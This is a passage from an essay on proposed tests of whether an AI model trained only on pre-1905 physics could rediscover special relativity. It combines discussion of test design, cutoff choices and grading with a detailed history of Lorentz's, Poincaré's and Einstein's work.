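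What the new models learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, their internal values closely matched the dimensions of the planet's ellipse, as in Kepler's account. With only two, they closely matched the force, as in Newton's. There is a simple reason for this. Over a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

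Without the last term, the planet would continue in a straight line. A model given only two positions can't fit an ellipse to the planet's past path, so to predict well it has to work out the acceleration, which gravity determines. Liu and colleagues relied on Newton's laws to choose two positions and knew to look for the force inside the model, so people had again supplied an important part of the answer.

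The models with 100 positions also made better predictions, so anyone choosing by accuracy would have preferred Kepler's account to Newton's. Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the original experiment, thinks researchers should also judge AI systems by how simple their theories are and how much they explain, according to Zhang's newspaper report.

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the test itself caused the poor result. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained model unchanged, and fitted a simple linear formula to estimate the force from the model's internal values. In unfamiliar solar systems, these estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After further training of the kind Vafa and colleagues used, the model's own answers had a correlation of only 0.05. Every star in the extra training data had the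 same mass, and Internò and colleagues think that such narrow data led the model to discard what it had learned about speed and distance.

Internò and colleagues make a good case that the extra training did damage. But narrow data can't explain the whole failure, because the larger experiment by Vafa and colleagues used stars with between half and five times the Sun's mass. The readings from the unchanged model were also wrong by about 25% on average. To fit the linear formula, Internò and colleagues needed examples of the true force, which they could calculate only because they knew Newton's law. The model's internal values probably contain much of the information needed to calculate the force, but a physicist had to know what to extract.

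### Formulas and assumptions

Zahavy credits the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber with the theory that discovery is compression, the search for a short program that accounts for many observations. BACON's run on the planets fits this theory well, because P²/D³ = 1 gives every planet's period from its distance. Zahavy objects that compression can't explain discoveries made with little data. The programs in this section had plenty of data, and they also had the advantage that people had chosen the variables.

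AI Feynman's 100 equations included several from special relativity. One was

t′ = (t − ux/c²)/√(1 − u²/c²),

which gives the time t′ of an event for an observer moving at speed u, when we measure its time as t and its position as x. The program found this formula from a table with columns for t, x, u, c and t′. Whoever made the table already knew that t and t′ could differ. A physicist who assumed that time is the same for everyone would have made a single column for time, and the program would have had no t′ to find a formula for. BACON could add a missing quantity, as it did for the wires, but it had no way to question what its existing columns meant. To reach special relativity from the physics of 1904, a machine would have to notice the assumption behind the single column and give it up.

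## The proposal to test a model on the discovery of relativity

A language model trained on the physics of 1904 would start from what physicists had written, including the experiments they couldn't explain, rather than from a table with a single column for time. Nobody would therefore have to choose its variables. Several people have proposed tests of this kind, with different cutoffs and targets.

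### Who proposed it

The idea of testing modern AI on past discoveries slightly predates the relativity proposal. In May 2024, *"Turing Tests" for an AI Scientist* listed seven discoveries for a machine to make, including that the planets circle the Sun. Each test came with its own limited data so that the machine would not be given the answer.

*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) proposed giving a machine all human knowledge from before a discovery. Its main example was special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, so in practice the cutoff would be 1904 or early 1905.

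Their paper came out in January 2025. In an interview the same month, Demis Hassabis asked whether a system could have come up with relativity from the information Einstein had. He offers this as a test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities that humans have, and he has repeated it since with different details. In *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI's Endgame*, a TIME profile by Perrigo (2025), the target was general relativity and there was no cutoff year. By July 2025 he had a cutoff of 1900 and wanted both special and general relativity, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. In September he suggested 1901 and special relativity alone, in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025). In February 2026 he suggested 1911 and general relativity, in a talk at the Indian Institute of Science,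 which published it as *Fireside Chat* (IISc, 2026).

A cutoff of 1900 makes the test harder than a cutoff of 1911, because the machine would have to discover special relativity on the way to general relativity. With the later cutoff, it could read six years of papers about special relativity.

Hassabis's claims for the test have also grown. On the podcast, he listed it as one of several signs he would look for, along with inventing a game as deep as Go. He wanted a system to show several of these signs, pass tens of thousands of ordinary tasks, and withstand a month or two of leading experts looking for flaws. In India, he called the relativity test "a true test of whether we have a full AGI system" and said machines were still a few years from passing it. His earlier position is easier to defend, because discovering a new theory of physics is poor evidence that a system can do most of the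 other things people can do.

Wolf was less hopeful about AI's future in *The Einstein AI model*, expecting "a country of yes-men on servers" because developers measure progress with questions whose answers people already know. He admired Einstein's nerve in assuming, against common sense, that light has the same speed for every observer, as special relativity requires. In a postscript he suggested testing a model on a recent discovery that shouldn't be in its training data, to see whether it starts to generate the right questions. This would avoid the work of training a historical model. But Wolf thinks such discoveries happen only once or twice a year, and examiners would have to test each one before new models were trained on text about it.

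Owain Evans, an AI researcher, proposed a more gradual measure. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) credits him with the name "vintage" for models trained only on old text. In his talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, he suggested showing such a model a text from just after its cutoff and measuring its surprise, which is the same prediction error that training reduces. Suppose a model with a 1904 cutoff averages four bits per token on ordinary physics papers from 1905 and on most of Einstein's relativity paper, but eight where he redefines what it means for two events to happen at the same time. That passage would be where he departed most from what physicists were writing. Examiners could also give the model hints and count how many it needs to fill in the idea.

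This method gives useful results even if no model can produce the theory. But the score depends on wording as well as ideas, so a radical claim in plain language could score lower than a dull one in odd language.

### A protocol

The most detailed plan is a revised version of the Einstein test from May 2026, which Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld wrote with the computer scientists David Harel and Peter Stone. It covers any great scientific breakthrough.

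1. The developers submit the design of their machine and its training procedure to a testing team.
2. A committee of experts chooses a breakthrough that the developers don't know about in advance. It assembles the knowledge available before that breakthrough and removes anything later.
3. The machine trains on this material and can return to it during the test. The testing team checks that no other knowledge entered its training.
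4. The team tells the machine which unsolved problems to work on, without pointing out the clues that later proved important.
5. Experts act as the machine's research assistants. If it asks for an experimental result, they supply it, provided that scientists of the period had it or could have obtained it. If the experiment was impossible at the time, the machine can design another way to do it.
6. The run ends when the machine announces an answer, right or wrong, or says that it can't find one.
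7. The examiners compare the answer formally with the historical discovery. The machine passes if its theory is equivalent or better.

Choosing the breakthrough after the developers have submitted their design is a good safeguard because it prevents them from building a machine around relativity. Turing had a similar reason for wanting a schoolmaster who didn't know how the machine worked. But the safeguard is expensive, because every breakthrough needs a newly trained model, and Evans put the cost of training a leading model at more than $200 million.

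The guidance in step 4 may be the hardest part to get right, because people who know the theory can easily give it away. In their 2025 version, Benrimoh and colleagues wanted historians to recover the questions that the discoverers asked before they knew what they would find, without giving the machine even the impression that an answer exists. But their own example breaks this rule. For special relativity, they would ask the machine to explain time dilation or the behaviour of light. Time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks, was a prediction of Einstein's theory that nobody had observed in 1904, so a machine that is asked to explain it has already received a large part of the answer. The 2026 version keeps the same example.

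The rules about experiments also need to be clearer. The 2025 version would bar the machine from any experiment that cost far more than those behind the original discovery. Einstein did no experiments for special relativity, so it is unclear which ones this rule would allow.

A formal comparison of equations can't show whether a machine interprets them as Einstein did, so somebody would also have to judge its explanation. As Zahavy recounts, Henri Poincaré and others already had the variable t′ that appears in Einstein's equations, but they regarded it as a fictitious time, useful for calculation. Einstein treated it as the time that a moving clock really shows.

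The protocol also leaves future organisers to set limits on time and computing power, choose the experts, and decide how many breakthroughs a machine must reproduce to pass. In 2025, Benrimoh and colleagues thought reproducing one would be remarkable and five or ten extraordinary. They planned a second stage, in which the winners would train on everything known today and try to solve current problems.

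### What a failure would show

The test relies on the inference that if a machine reaches an answer that was not in its training data, it has made a conceptual leap. Benrimoh and colleagues argue that, after such a result, people could hardly deny that the machine was creative without also questioning what is special about human intelligence.

The strength of the inference depends on how often a machine would pass or fail for other reasons. Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 50% chance that a machine can form new concepts. If it can, it has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching special relativity. If it can't, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeming to, perhaps because of a leaked hint or a generous judge. A pass would then raise the examiner's estimate from 50% to about 91%, while a failure would lower it only to 49.8%. If the machine were equally likely to pass whether or not it could form new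 concepts, a pass would not change the estimate.

Failing the test is weak evidence that a model lacks general intelligence, because nearly every physicist of 1904 also failed to discover special relativity. Many of them knew the unexplained experiments well, and some worked on them for years, yet nobody concludes that they lacked general intelligence. Hassabis could reply that his definition covers everything a human brain can do, including what Einstein's did. That is consistent, but it means that a machine could equal almost every physicist who has ever lived and still not count as AGI.

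A machine would also differ from a physicist in what it had to work with. Benrimoh and colleagues point out that it could read far more than any person, and Evans adds that it could combine texts from different civilisations that no single scholar or library had. But it would have no laboratory and no experience of handling objects, unless its builders provided a substitute. Benrimoh and colleagues would allow simulated senses and teams of machines that argue with each other.

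The greatest handicap is probably the amount of text. Evans estimates that a leading model might need 50 trillion words. TypewriterLM, with its 1913 cutoff, had about 40 billion, less than a thousandth as many. A historical model could fail because it never properly learned the physics of its day, rather than because it couldn't make a conceptual leap.

Benrimoh and colleagues accept that a machine might fail on old data and still make great discoveries with today's. But they argue that human brains become expert after reading relatively little, so a machine with the right design should be able to do so too. That is reasonable to expect of an ideal machine, but it doesn't help much in interpreting a language model's failure, because language models are already known to need much more text to learn than people do.

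### What a success would show

A pass could come from making many attempts. If each run has probability p of producing the right idea, the chance that at least one of n runs does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1 in 1,000, a single run will almost certainly fail, but 1,000 runs have a 63% chance of including a success, and 10,000 runs are almost certain to include one. A person who knows relativity and picks the good answer out of the 10,000 has done an important part of the work. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, argue that new ideas are easy to produce when a machine can try enough of them, and that judging which are worth pursuing is harder.

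The machine should therefore have to choose its own best answer, and the testers should fix the number of runs in advance and publish the failures. Under those rules, I would not hold a large number of attempts against the machine, because the physicists of 1904 also made many attempts between them, and we remember Einstein because his worked.

 

The surviving record could also favour the machine. Evans describes "a shadow of the future on past data", which arises because what people keep depends on what they care about. Suppose 1,000 papers discussed light and motion before 1905, and 20 of them pointed towards relativity. If libraries later kept and scanned all 20 but only a quarter of the others, the share pointing towards relativity would rise from 2% to about 7.5%. A search for later knowledge would not detect this bias, because every paper in the collection would date from before 1905.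 Complete runs of journals would reduce the bias, because they include the papers that led nowhere.

The choice of problem has a similar effect. Physicists in 1904 had many puzzles and didn't know which had a deep solution. A committee that sets the machine to work on light and motion gives it information those physicists lacked.

Finally, a genuine pass by a model that had read the work of Einstein's predecessors would be impressive, but it might also show that the last step to relativity was smaller than people think. Evans's measure of surprise could help to distinguish a capable model from an easy step, by measuring how far the theory was from what others were writing.

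### Whether a language model could make the jump

Zahavy expects today's language models to fail. He starts from a diagram Einstein drew in a letter. In it, a curved line jumps from experience up to a set of axioms, and logic leads down from the axioms to testable predictions. Zahavy argues that neither induction nor deduction can make the jump.

Induction needs data that contradict the old theory, and almost none contradicted Newton's theory of gravity. Experiments had shown that all bodies fall equally fast to within about one part in a billion. The one known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain by proposing an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. A program trained to reduce its prediction errors would therefore have had almost no error to reduce. Zahavy thinks it would more likely have added a planet like Vulcan than replaced Newton's concepts of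 space and time.

Deduction has to start from axioms. Zahavy accepts that a model might notice a contradiction between two theories, much as it finds a bug in a program. But someone who notices that the constant speed of light conflicts with Newton's universal time still doesn't know which assumption to replace, or with what.

Einstein imagined an observer in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. Objects the observer releases all seem to fall at the same rate, as they would under gravity. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, which is called the equivalence principle. Zahavy thinks this depended on imagining physical sensations, and that a machine would need a simulated world in which it can act. According to the news site The Decoder, he concedes that language models can do ordinary abduction, such as matching symptoms to a known disease,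 but denies that they can invent a cause nobody has described.

Zahavy's point about missing errors applies much less well to special relativity. He says physicists had a serious anomaly to explain, because the Michelson–Morley experiment had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. An anomaly alone doesn't supply the new axioms, but it gives a machine something to explain. Even for gravity, a lack of errors in predicting orbits doesn't mean that a language model would have no errors to learn from in text. It learns to predict what physicists wrote, including their complaints about theories that fit the data. Zahavy says that Einstein's motive was a conceptual conflict of this kind, between Newton's instantaneous force and the newer theories of fields.

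Others doubt that the jump requires imagined sensations. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, give the example of Max Planck, who in 1900 proposed that energy comes in units proportional to frequency, E = hν, to account for the light that hot bodies emit. He didn't have to imagine being anywhere to do this. Balani and Panda still think language models lack a physical mechanism that makes errors consequential enough to force a change of mind. Their argument concerns models whose parameters stay fixed while they answer, so it may not apply to the Einstein test, where Benrimoh and colleagues would let a machine retrain itself during the run.

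*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) divides the jump into four steps and tests the first two. Fourteen models received problems whose stated constraints ruled out the answer they would normally give. Several found a correct answer instead, which counts against the idea that language models can only repeat the usual response. But the researchers supplied the constraints, whereas Einstein had to work out for himself which ones to impose.

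Shalyt and colleagues agree with Zahavy that general relativity came from neither induction nor deduction, but they see no fundamental limit on machine creativity. They cite recent mathematical results, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture found by Anthropic's model Fable. In their view, machines mainly lack the judgment to recognise a promising principle and stay with it for years while most of the field disagrees. Physicists rarely write down how they do this, so models have little text to learn it from. This explanation seems more plausible than a structural incapacity, and if it is right, better training might help.

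The version of the test that Hassabis proposed in India is a poor way to settle this dispute, because the training data of a model with a 1911 cutoff could include the jump that Zahavy thinks the model can't make. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that gravity bends light. The model would still have to work out that gravity is the curvature of space and time, and then find the equations, but Zahavy regards much of that later work as deduction. Training data that ends in 1904 would give a model no such help with special relativity.

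## What special relativity required, and what was known before 1904

By the end of 1904, physicists had published most of the equations of special relativity. A model trained on their work could reproduce many of these equations from memory, so an examiner has to know which parts of its answer are new.

### A fixed speed of light

In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell brought electricity and magnetism together in one set of equations. They imply that electric and magnetic waves travel through empty space at a speed of

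c = 1/√(μ₀ε₀),

where μ₀ and ε₀ are constants that physicists can measure with electric charges and currents. The result is about 300,000 km per second, which is the speed of light, so Maxwell concluded that light is a wave of this kind.

Speeds normally add. If you walk forwards at 5 km/h on a train going at 100 km/h, you pass the track at 105 km/h. By the same rule, if you chased a beam of light at half its speed, it should pull away from you at only half the speed of light. But Maxwell's equations give a single speed, and it was unclear which observer would measure it. Physicists usually thought it was an observer at rest in the ether, the supposed medium of light (Giacomini, 2025, *Lorentz, Poincaré, Einstein, and the Genesis of the Theory of Special Relativity*). On this view, anyone moving through the ether would find light faster in some directions than in others.

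### The Michelson–Morley experiment

The Earth orbits the Sun at about 30 km per second, so it should move through the ether. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect this motion, and reported the result in *On the Relative Motion of the Earth and the Luminiferous Ether*. They split a beam of light in two, sent the halves along perpendicular paths of equal length D, and brought them back together. The recombined light formed a pattern of bright and dark stripes, called fringes. If one half falls behind by a whole wavelength, the pattern moves by one fringe.

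Suppose the apparatus moves through the ether at speed v in the direction of the first path. The light takes D/(c − v) to reach the far mirror, which is moving away from it, and D/(c + v) to return. Over the round trip it covers about 2D(1 + v²/c²). On the second path, the light has to travel slightly diagonally to meet the moving mirror, and covers about 2D(1 + v²/2c²). The difference is Dv²/c². A quarter turn of the apparatus swaps the two paths, so the pattern should move by twice this amount, 2Dv²/c².

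Michelson and Morley used extra mirrors to lengthen each path to about 11 metres, or 20 million wavelengths of yellow light. The Earth's orbital speed is a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, which makes v²/c² one part in 100 million. The expected shift was therefore

2 × 20,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 0.4 of a fringe.

Michelson and Morley mounted their apparatus on a stone slab floating in mercury and turned it once every six minutes while they watched the fringes. They found that the shift was certainly less than a twentieth of what they expected, and probably less than a fortieth, which is 0.01 of a fringe. Since the shift depends on the square of the speed, this meant the Earth was probably moving through the nearby ether at less than a sixth of its orbital speed.

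Michelson and Morley didn't conclude that there was no ether. They thought the solar system's motion might have happened to cancel the Earth's orbital motion, and planned to repeat the experiment every three months. They also suggested trying it on a mountain top, where the Earth might drag the ether along less. A reader in 1904 would have learned from their paper that the ether theory had a problem, but would have found no hint that the problem involved time.

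### In print by the end of 1903

George FitzGerald, an Irish physicist, suggested in 1889 that bodies shrink in the direction they move through the ether. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz independently proposed the same thing in 1892. If the first path shrinks by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²), the two halves of the beam take the same time and the fringes stay still. The Earth would be about 6 centimetres shorter in the direction of its motion.

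Lorentz added a second idea in his 1895 book, *Attempt at a Theory of Electrical and Optical Phenomena in Moving Bodies*. He wanted to treat optics in a moving laboratory as if the laboratory were at rest, and found that he could do so, to a good approximation, if he replaced the time t with

t′ = t − vx/c²,

where x is the position in the direction of motion. He called t′ the local time, because it differs from place to place. At first it was mainly an aid to calculation. The German physicist Woldemar Voigt had used the same formula for time in 1887, in a mathematical paper on waves that attracted little notice. In a book of 1900, Joseph Larmor published equations equivalent to the full set that now carries Lorentz's name, though he vouched for them only as an approximation. Larmor also worked out that electrons in a moving atom would take longer to complete their orbits.

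The French mathematician Henri Poincaré gave local time a physical meaning. In an essay of 1898 he asked how anyone can know that two distant events happen at the same time. As Giacomini recounts, Poincaré answered that people set distant clocks by light signals and adopt the convention that light takes equally long in both directions. In 1900 he worked out what would happen if these people were moving through the ether without knowing it.

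Suppose stations A and B are one light-second apart (the distance light travels in a second), and both move at 30 km per second, with B in front. A light signal from A has to catch up with B, so it takes 1.0001 seconds. Observers at the stations believe they are at rest, so they allow one second for the journey and set B's clock 0.0001 seconds behind A's. Lorentz's formula for local time gives the same difference, because vx/c² is 0.0001 seconds when x is one light-second. Clocks that moving observers set by light signals would therefore show Lorentz's local time.

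Poincaré was unhappy with the rest of Lorentz's theory. According to *Poincaré, the Dynamics of the Electron, and Relativity* (Damour, 2017), he complained in 1899 that the shrinking of bodies looked like a nudge from nature to hide the Earth's motion, and asked whether each more accurate experiment would need another nudge. He thought it very likely that optical effects depend only on the relative motion of the bodies involved, and that a good theory would prove this exactly and all at once. In his 1902 book *Science and Hypothesis*, he proposed postulating that absolute motion cannot be detected and studying the consequences. He credited this plan to Lorentz.

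By then more experiments had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. In 1902 Lord Rayleigh looked for signs that the supposed shrinking changed how transparent bodies bend light. In 1903 Frederick Trouton and Henry Noble hung a charged capacitor on a fine wire to see whether motion through the ether would make it turn.

### What 1904 and early 1905 added

In May 1904 Lorentz (1904), in *Electromagnetic Phenomena in a System Moving with Any Velocity*, answered Poincaré's complaint. He admitted that inventing a special hypothesis for each new result was "somewhat artificial", and gave equations meant to hold at any speed below that of light. In modern notation, the important ones are

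x′ = γ(x − vt) and t′ = γ(t − vx/c²), where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

These equations are now called the Lorentz transformation. They convert the position x and time t of an event into its position x′ and time t′ in a system moving at speed v. Lorentz's version looks different because his x stands for the modern x − vt. An examiner who compared only the symbols would mark a correct answer in his notation as wrong.

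Lorentz used the transformation to show that Maxwell's equations for empty space keep exactly the same form in a moving system. With moving charges, his version worked only approximately. He also had to assume that electrons flatten as they move, and that every force holding matter together changes with motion the same way electric forces do.

In September 1904 Poincaré gave a lecture in St Louis, which appeared in one English translation as *The Present and the Future of Mathematical Physics* (1906). He listed the "principle of relativity" among the main principles of physics. It holds that the laws of physics are the same for a stationary observer and for one in uniform motion, so neither can tell which of them is moving. He explained again how moving observers would set their clocks by light, and added that the clocks "will not mark the true time".

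Giacomini (2026), in *Henri Poincaré's Saint Louis Lecture of 1904*, traces how quickly the lecture spread. It came out in French in November 1904 and in English in January 1905, and mathematicians in Göttingen were discussing it by the end of that month. In the lecture, Poincaré suggested that physics might need a new mechanics in which nothing could go faster than light. On 5 June 1905 he published a short note that corrected Lorentz's treatment of moving charges. Einstein's paper reached the journal *Annalen der Physik* on 30 June.

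### Einstein's two postulates

*On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies* (Einstein, 1905) starts with a magnet and a wire. If the magnet moves towards the wire, Maxwell's theory says that an electric field appears and drives a current. If the wire moves towards the magnet, there is no electric field, but a different force drives the same current. Physicists had known about this effect since 1831. Einstein found it odd that the theory explained it in two ways when it depends only on the relative motion. He also mentioned the failed attempts to detect the Earth's motion, without naming Michelson. A prompt that features the Michelson–Morley experiment therefore gives a machine a different clue from the one Einstein put first.

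He then made two assumptions.

1. The laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion.
2. Light travels through empty space at speed c, whatever the motion of its source.

Neither was strange in itself. Poincaré had already stated the first, and physicists would expect the second of a wave in an ether, since the speed of sound in air doesn't depend on the speed of its source. But together they imply that every observer measures the same speed for the same beam of light, which contradicts the ordinary addition of speeds. Einstein called the two "only apparently irreconcilable", because the contradiction rests on a hidden assumption about time.

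### The relativity of simultaneity

In a thought experiment, a carriage passes a platform at 60% of the speed of light, and a lamp in the middle of the carriage flashes. For a passenger, the light travels the same distance at the same speed towards each end, so it reaches both ends at the same moment.

For someone on the platform, the light also travels at c in both directions, but the rear end moves towards the flash and the front end moves away from it. Suppose each end is 300 metres from the lamp as measured from the platform. In a microsecond, light covers 300 metres and the train covers 180, so the light meets the rear after 300/(300 + 180) = 0.625 microseconds and catches the front after 300/(300 − 180) = 2.5 microseconds. The two arrivals are simultaneous for the passenger and 1.875 microseconds apart for the person on the platform.

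By the first postulate, neither observer has a better claim to be at rest, so neither is mistaken. Einstein concluded that "we cannot attach any absolute signification to the concept of simultaneity". Observers who disagree about which distant events happen at the same time can also disagree about the length of a moving object, because measuring it means noting the positions of both ends at the same time. The contradiction between the postulates disappears because it depended on the ordinary addition of speeds, which is valid only if everyone measures the same lengths and times.

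### Deriving the equations

Einstein derived the transformation from his rule for setting clocks, in several pages. Textbooks often use a shorter route. Let one observer use x and t, and let another, moving at speed v, use x′ and t′. Both set their clocks to zero as they pass each other. If time were the same for everyone, then x′ would equal x − vt. Allow instead for an unknown factor γ:

x′ = γ(x − vt).

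By the first postulate, the second observer must be able to use the same formula with the direction of motion reversed:

x = γ(x′ + vt′).

Now suppose a light flashes as they pass. By the second postulate, both find that it travels at c, so x = ct and x′ = ct′. Putting these into the two formulas gives

ct′ = γ(c − v)t and ct = γ(c + v)t′.

Multiplying the two equations and cancelling tt′ leaves c² = γ²(c² − v²), so γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). Eliminating x′ from the first two formulas then gives t′ = γ(t − vx/c²). This is the Lorentz transformation, and the derivation requires no assumptions about electrons, forces or the ether.

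The rule for adding speeds follows by division. If something moves at speed u inside a carriage that itself moves at speed v, its speed past the platform is

w = (u + v)/(1 + uv/c²).

Adding 0.5c to 0.5c gives c/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8c, where c is the speed of light. If u is c, then w is also c, as the second postulate requires. For the walker on the train, the correction is far too small to notice.

A moving clock also runs slow, by the factor γ. Einstein pointed out that a clock taken on a round trip would return showing less elapsed time than one that stayed at home. He also predicted that, because of the Earth's rotation, a clock at the equator would lose about a ten-millionth of a second a day relative to one at a pole. In fact, clocks at sea level run at the same rate in both places, because a gravitational effect that Einstein did not yet know about cancels the difference. An examiner who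 graded a 1905 answer by today's physics would therefore mark Einstein's prediction wrong.

A machine could also derive the equations without assuming anything about light, as de Lange and Raab (2026) do in *On the Special Theory of Relativity and Electromagnetism*. They start from the relativity principle and the assumption that space is the same everywhere and in every direction. This gives a transformation like Lorentz's, but with an unknown constant speed V in place of c. To find V, they use Hippolyte Fizeau's 1851 measurement of the speed of light in flowing water. The water sped the light up by only about 44% of the water's speed, and the transformation's rule for adding speeds gives this figure if V equals c.

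They aim to support the physicist Frederick Lindemann, who liked to say that people could have reached relativity by pure logic soon after Newton. The mathematics is sound, but nobody published such a derivation until 1910, five years after Einstein's paper, and it is much easier to find for someone who already knows the result. Still, a machine that derived relativity this way would deserve as much credit as one that followed Einstein.

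### The same equations with a different meaning

Lorentz's theory, with Poincaré's corrections, makes the same predictions as Einstein's. Lorentz's version has an ether, and clocks at rest in it keep the true time. Bodies moving through the ether really shrink, and moving clocks really run slow, because motion changes the forces inside them.

Two observers who pass each other can't tell from their clocks which of them is moving through the ether, even if only one is moving and only his clocks run slow. To check the rate of the other observer's clock as it goes past, the moving observer has to compare it with at least two clocks of his own, one at each end of a stretch of its path. He has set those clocks by light signals on the assumption that he is at rest, so they disagree in true time, just as the clocks at Poincaré's stations did. This error makes the other observer's clock seem slow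 to him by exactly the factor by which his own clocks are slowed. Each observer therefore finds the other's clock slow, as Einstein's theory also predicts, and no experiment reveals the ether.

Einstein therefore added a new interpretation of time. He treated t′ as the time of the moving system, with the same standing as t, and dropped the idea of a true time behind them both. The ether became "superfluous". The shrinking of moving objects and the slowing of moving clocks no longer needed to be explained by forces, because they follow from how observers in relative motion measure length and time. The theory also became more general. Lorentz had to assume that every force, including undiscovered ones, changes with motion as electric forces do. In Einstein's theory, any new force has to obey the first postulate.

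In his St Louis lecture, Poincaré asked what would happen if observers could signal with something faster than light, such as gravity, which the astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace had thought was at least a million times faster. Clocks set by light would then disagree with the new signals and reveal who was moving. This is a sensible worry for someone who thinks local time is only an appearance produced by light. Einstein's first postulate rules it out, because gravity must also obey the same laws for every observer. Poincaré soon resolved the problem differently, proposing in his June 1905 note that gravity travels at the speed of light.

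### How much was already Lorentz's and Poincaré's

Historians disagree about who deserves credit for special relativity, partly because they disagree about what the theory is. Ginoux (2025) emphasises the equations. By early June 1905 Poincaré had stated the principle of relativity, corrected Lorentz's transformation and named it after him. *Poincaré et le principe de relativité* (Paty, 1996) also credits Poincaré with the formula for combining speeds, which Lorentz had not given. In 1921 Lorentz wrote that he had not established the principle of relativity as "rigorously and universally true", and credited Poincaré with formulating it.

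Galina Weinstein, whom Ginoux is answering, argues that Poincaré and Einstein set clocks in similar ways but interpreted them within different theories, because Poincaré's definitions of time still depended on the ether. The evidence on this point favours her. Poincaré distinguished local time from true time in 1904, and Walter (2014), in *Poincaré on clocks in motion*, uses newly discovered manuscripts to argue that he at first ignored the slowing of moving clocks and acknowledged it only in 1909. If the test is about forming a new concept of time, it should look for Einstein's step, even though Poincaré had most of the mathematics first.

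Scholars also dispute what Einstein had read. In a 1955 letter cited in a note in the Einstein Papers, he said that in 1905 he knew Lorentz's 1895 book but not the later work. Ginoux sees no reason to believe him, and points out that Einstein cited his predecessors in his other papers. Giacomini provides better evidence, noting that in February 1905 a journal for which Einstein wrote reviews printed a clear summary of Lorentz's 1904 paper, including the new formula for local time. Ginoux also notes that the title of Einstein's paper matches a phrase from the St Louis lecture, but this is weak evidence because "moving bodies" was a standard phrase that Lorentz had used in the title of his 1895 book.

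None of this proves that Einstein read the later papers. Giacomini (2026) explains in *Conrad Habicht's 1914 Manuscript on Special Relativity* that the people closest to Einstein left no detailed account of how he reached the theory. This uncertainty doesn't affect a relativity test, because a historical model's training data should include whatever was available before its cutoff, whether or not Einstein saw it.

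Ntounis, Schwartzman and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Signatures of Conceptual Reorganization*, tried to measure how far relativity reorganised the scientific literature around it. They used a neural network to sort 2,314 documents by meaning into ten topics. They removed one topic at a time and measured how much this changed the arrangement of the topics before and after a dividing year. Removing special relativity had the largest effect, six times that of the next topic. The best-fitting dividing year was 1902, three years before Einstein's paper.

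That date is weak evidence that the change began before Einstein. Only 62 documents passed the sorting, and only 16 of those were about relativity. One of the 16 was Emil Cohn's 1904 paper on a rival theory of moving bodies, and without it the effect falls by two-thirds. Cohn's paper probably explains the date as well. The measurement for each year included documents from two years on either side, so a paper from 1904 would first affect the figure for 1902.

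### What each cutoff leaves to discover

The choice of cutoff changes the test a great deal. The table assumes that the training data contain everything in print at the cutoff.

| Training data end | Important work already in print | What remains to be found |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 1900 | Michelson–Morley, the shrinking of bodies, local time, Poincaré's 1898 essay on simultaneity | What local time means for clocks, the two postulates together, the derivation, the end of true time |
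| End of 1901 | Also Poincaré's 1900 account of moving clocks, and Larmor's equations | The two postulates together, the derivation, the end of true time |
| End of 1903 | Also *Science and Hypothesis* and the Trouton–Noble experiment | The same, with a strong hint about the first postulate |
| Mid-1905 | Also Lorentz's 1904 transformation, the St Louis lecture and Poincaré's June note | Mainly the derivation from two postulates and the end of true time |
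| 1911 | Special relativity and Einstein's equivalence principle | General relativity |

A cutoff of "1900" is ambiguous because Poincaré's paper on moving clocks came out that year. An examiner using a June 1905 cutoff would likewise have to decide whether to include his note of 5 June.

The language of the training text also matters, because Lorentz published his 1895 book in German and Poincaré wrote in French. English text up to the end of 1903 would include FitzGerald and Larmor, but might include little about local time and almost nothing about setting clocks by light. A model trained only on that text would therefore have a harder task than the table suggests. By early 1905 most of these ideas were available in English, since Lorentz wrote his 1904 paper in English and the St Louis lecture had appeared in translation.

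A model with the 1911 cutoff could have read Einstein's calculation that starlight passing close to the Sun should bend by 0.83 arcseconds. The finished theory of 1915 gives about twice that angle, because space is curved as well as time. An answer of 0.83 may therefore be copied from Einstein's paper, but a model that reaches 1.7 by a valid argument has gone beyond anything in its training data.

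### Grading an answer

A machine could get part of the way to special relativity, so a single pass mark would discard most of the information in the test. An examiner could use six levels instead. The last column shows how much of each level a model whose training data stops at the end of 1903 might recall rather than derive.

| Level | What the answer contains | In print by the end of 1903 |
|---|---|---|
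| 1 | The conflict between a fixed speed of light, the addition of speeds and the failure to detect the ether | Yes |
| 2 | A repair that keeps true time, such as shrinking bodies | Yes |
| 3 | The two postulates, adopted together as a starting point | Only separately |
| 4 | The conclusion that simultaneity depends on the observer's motion and that there is no true time | Only in part, because Poincaré called simultaneity a convention but kept a true time |
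| 5 | The Lorentz transformation and the rule for adding speeds, derived from the postulates | Larmor's equations, but not this derivation |
| 6 | A correct consequence that nobody had published | No |

A machine might reach the levels out of order. It could write down the equations of level 5 by improving on Larmor's work and still assume a true time, much as Lorentz did. The examiner should therefore mark the equations and the interpretation separately, and give credit for level 5 only if the machine shows how the equations follow from its assumptions. Anything the prompt supplies, such as the constant speed of light, shouldn't count towards the machine's level.

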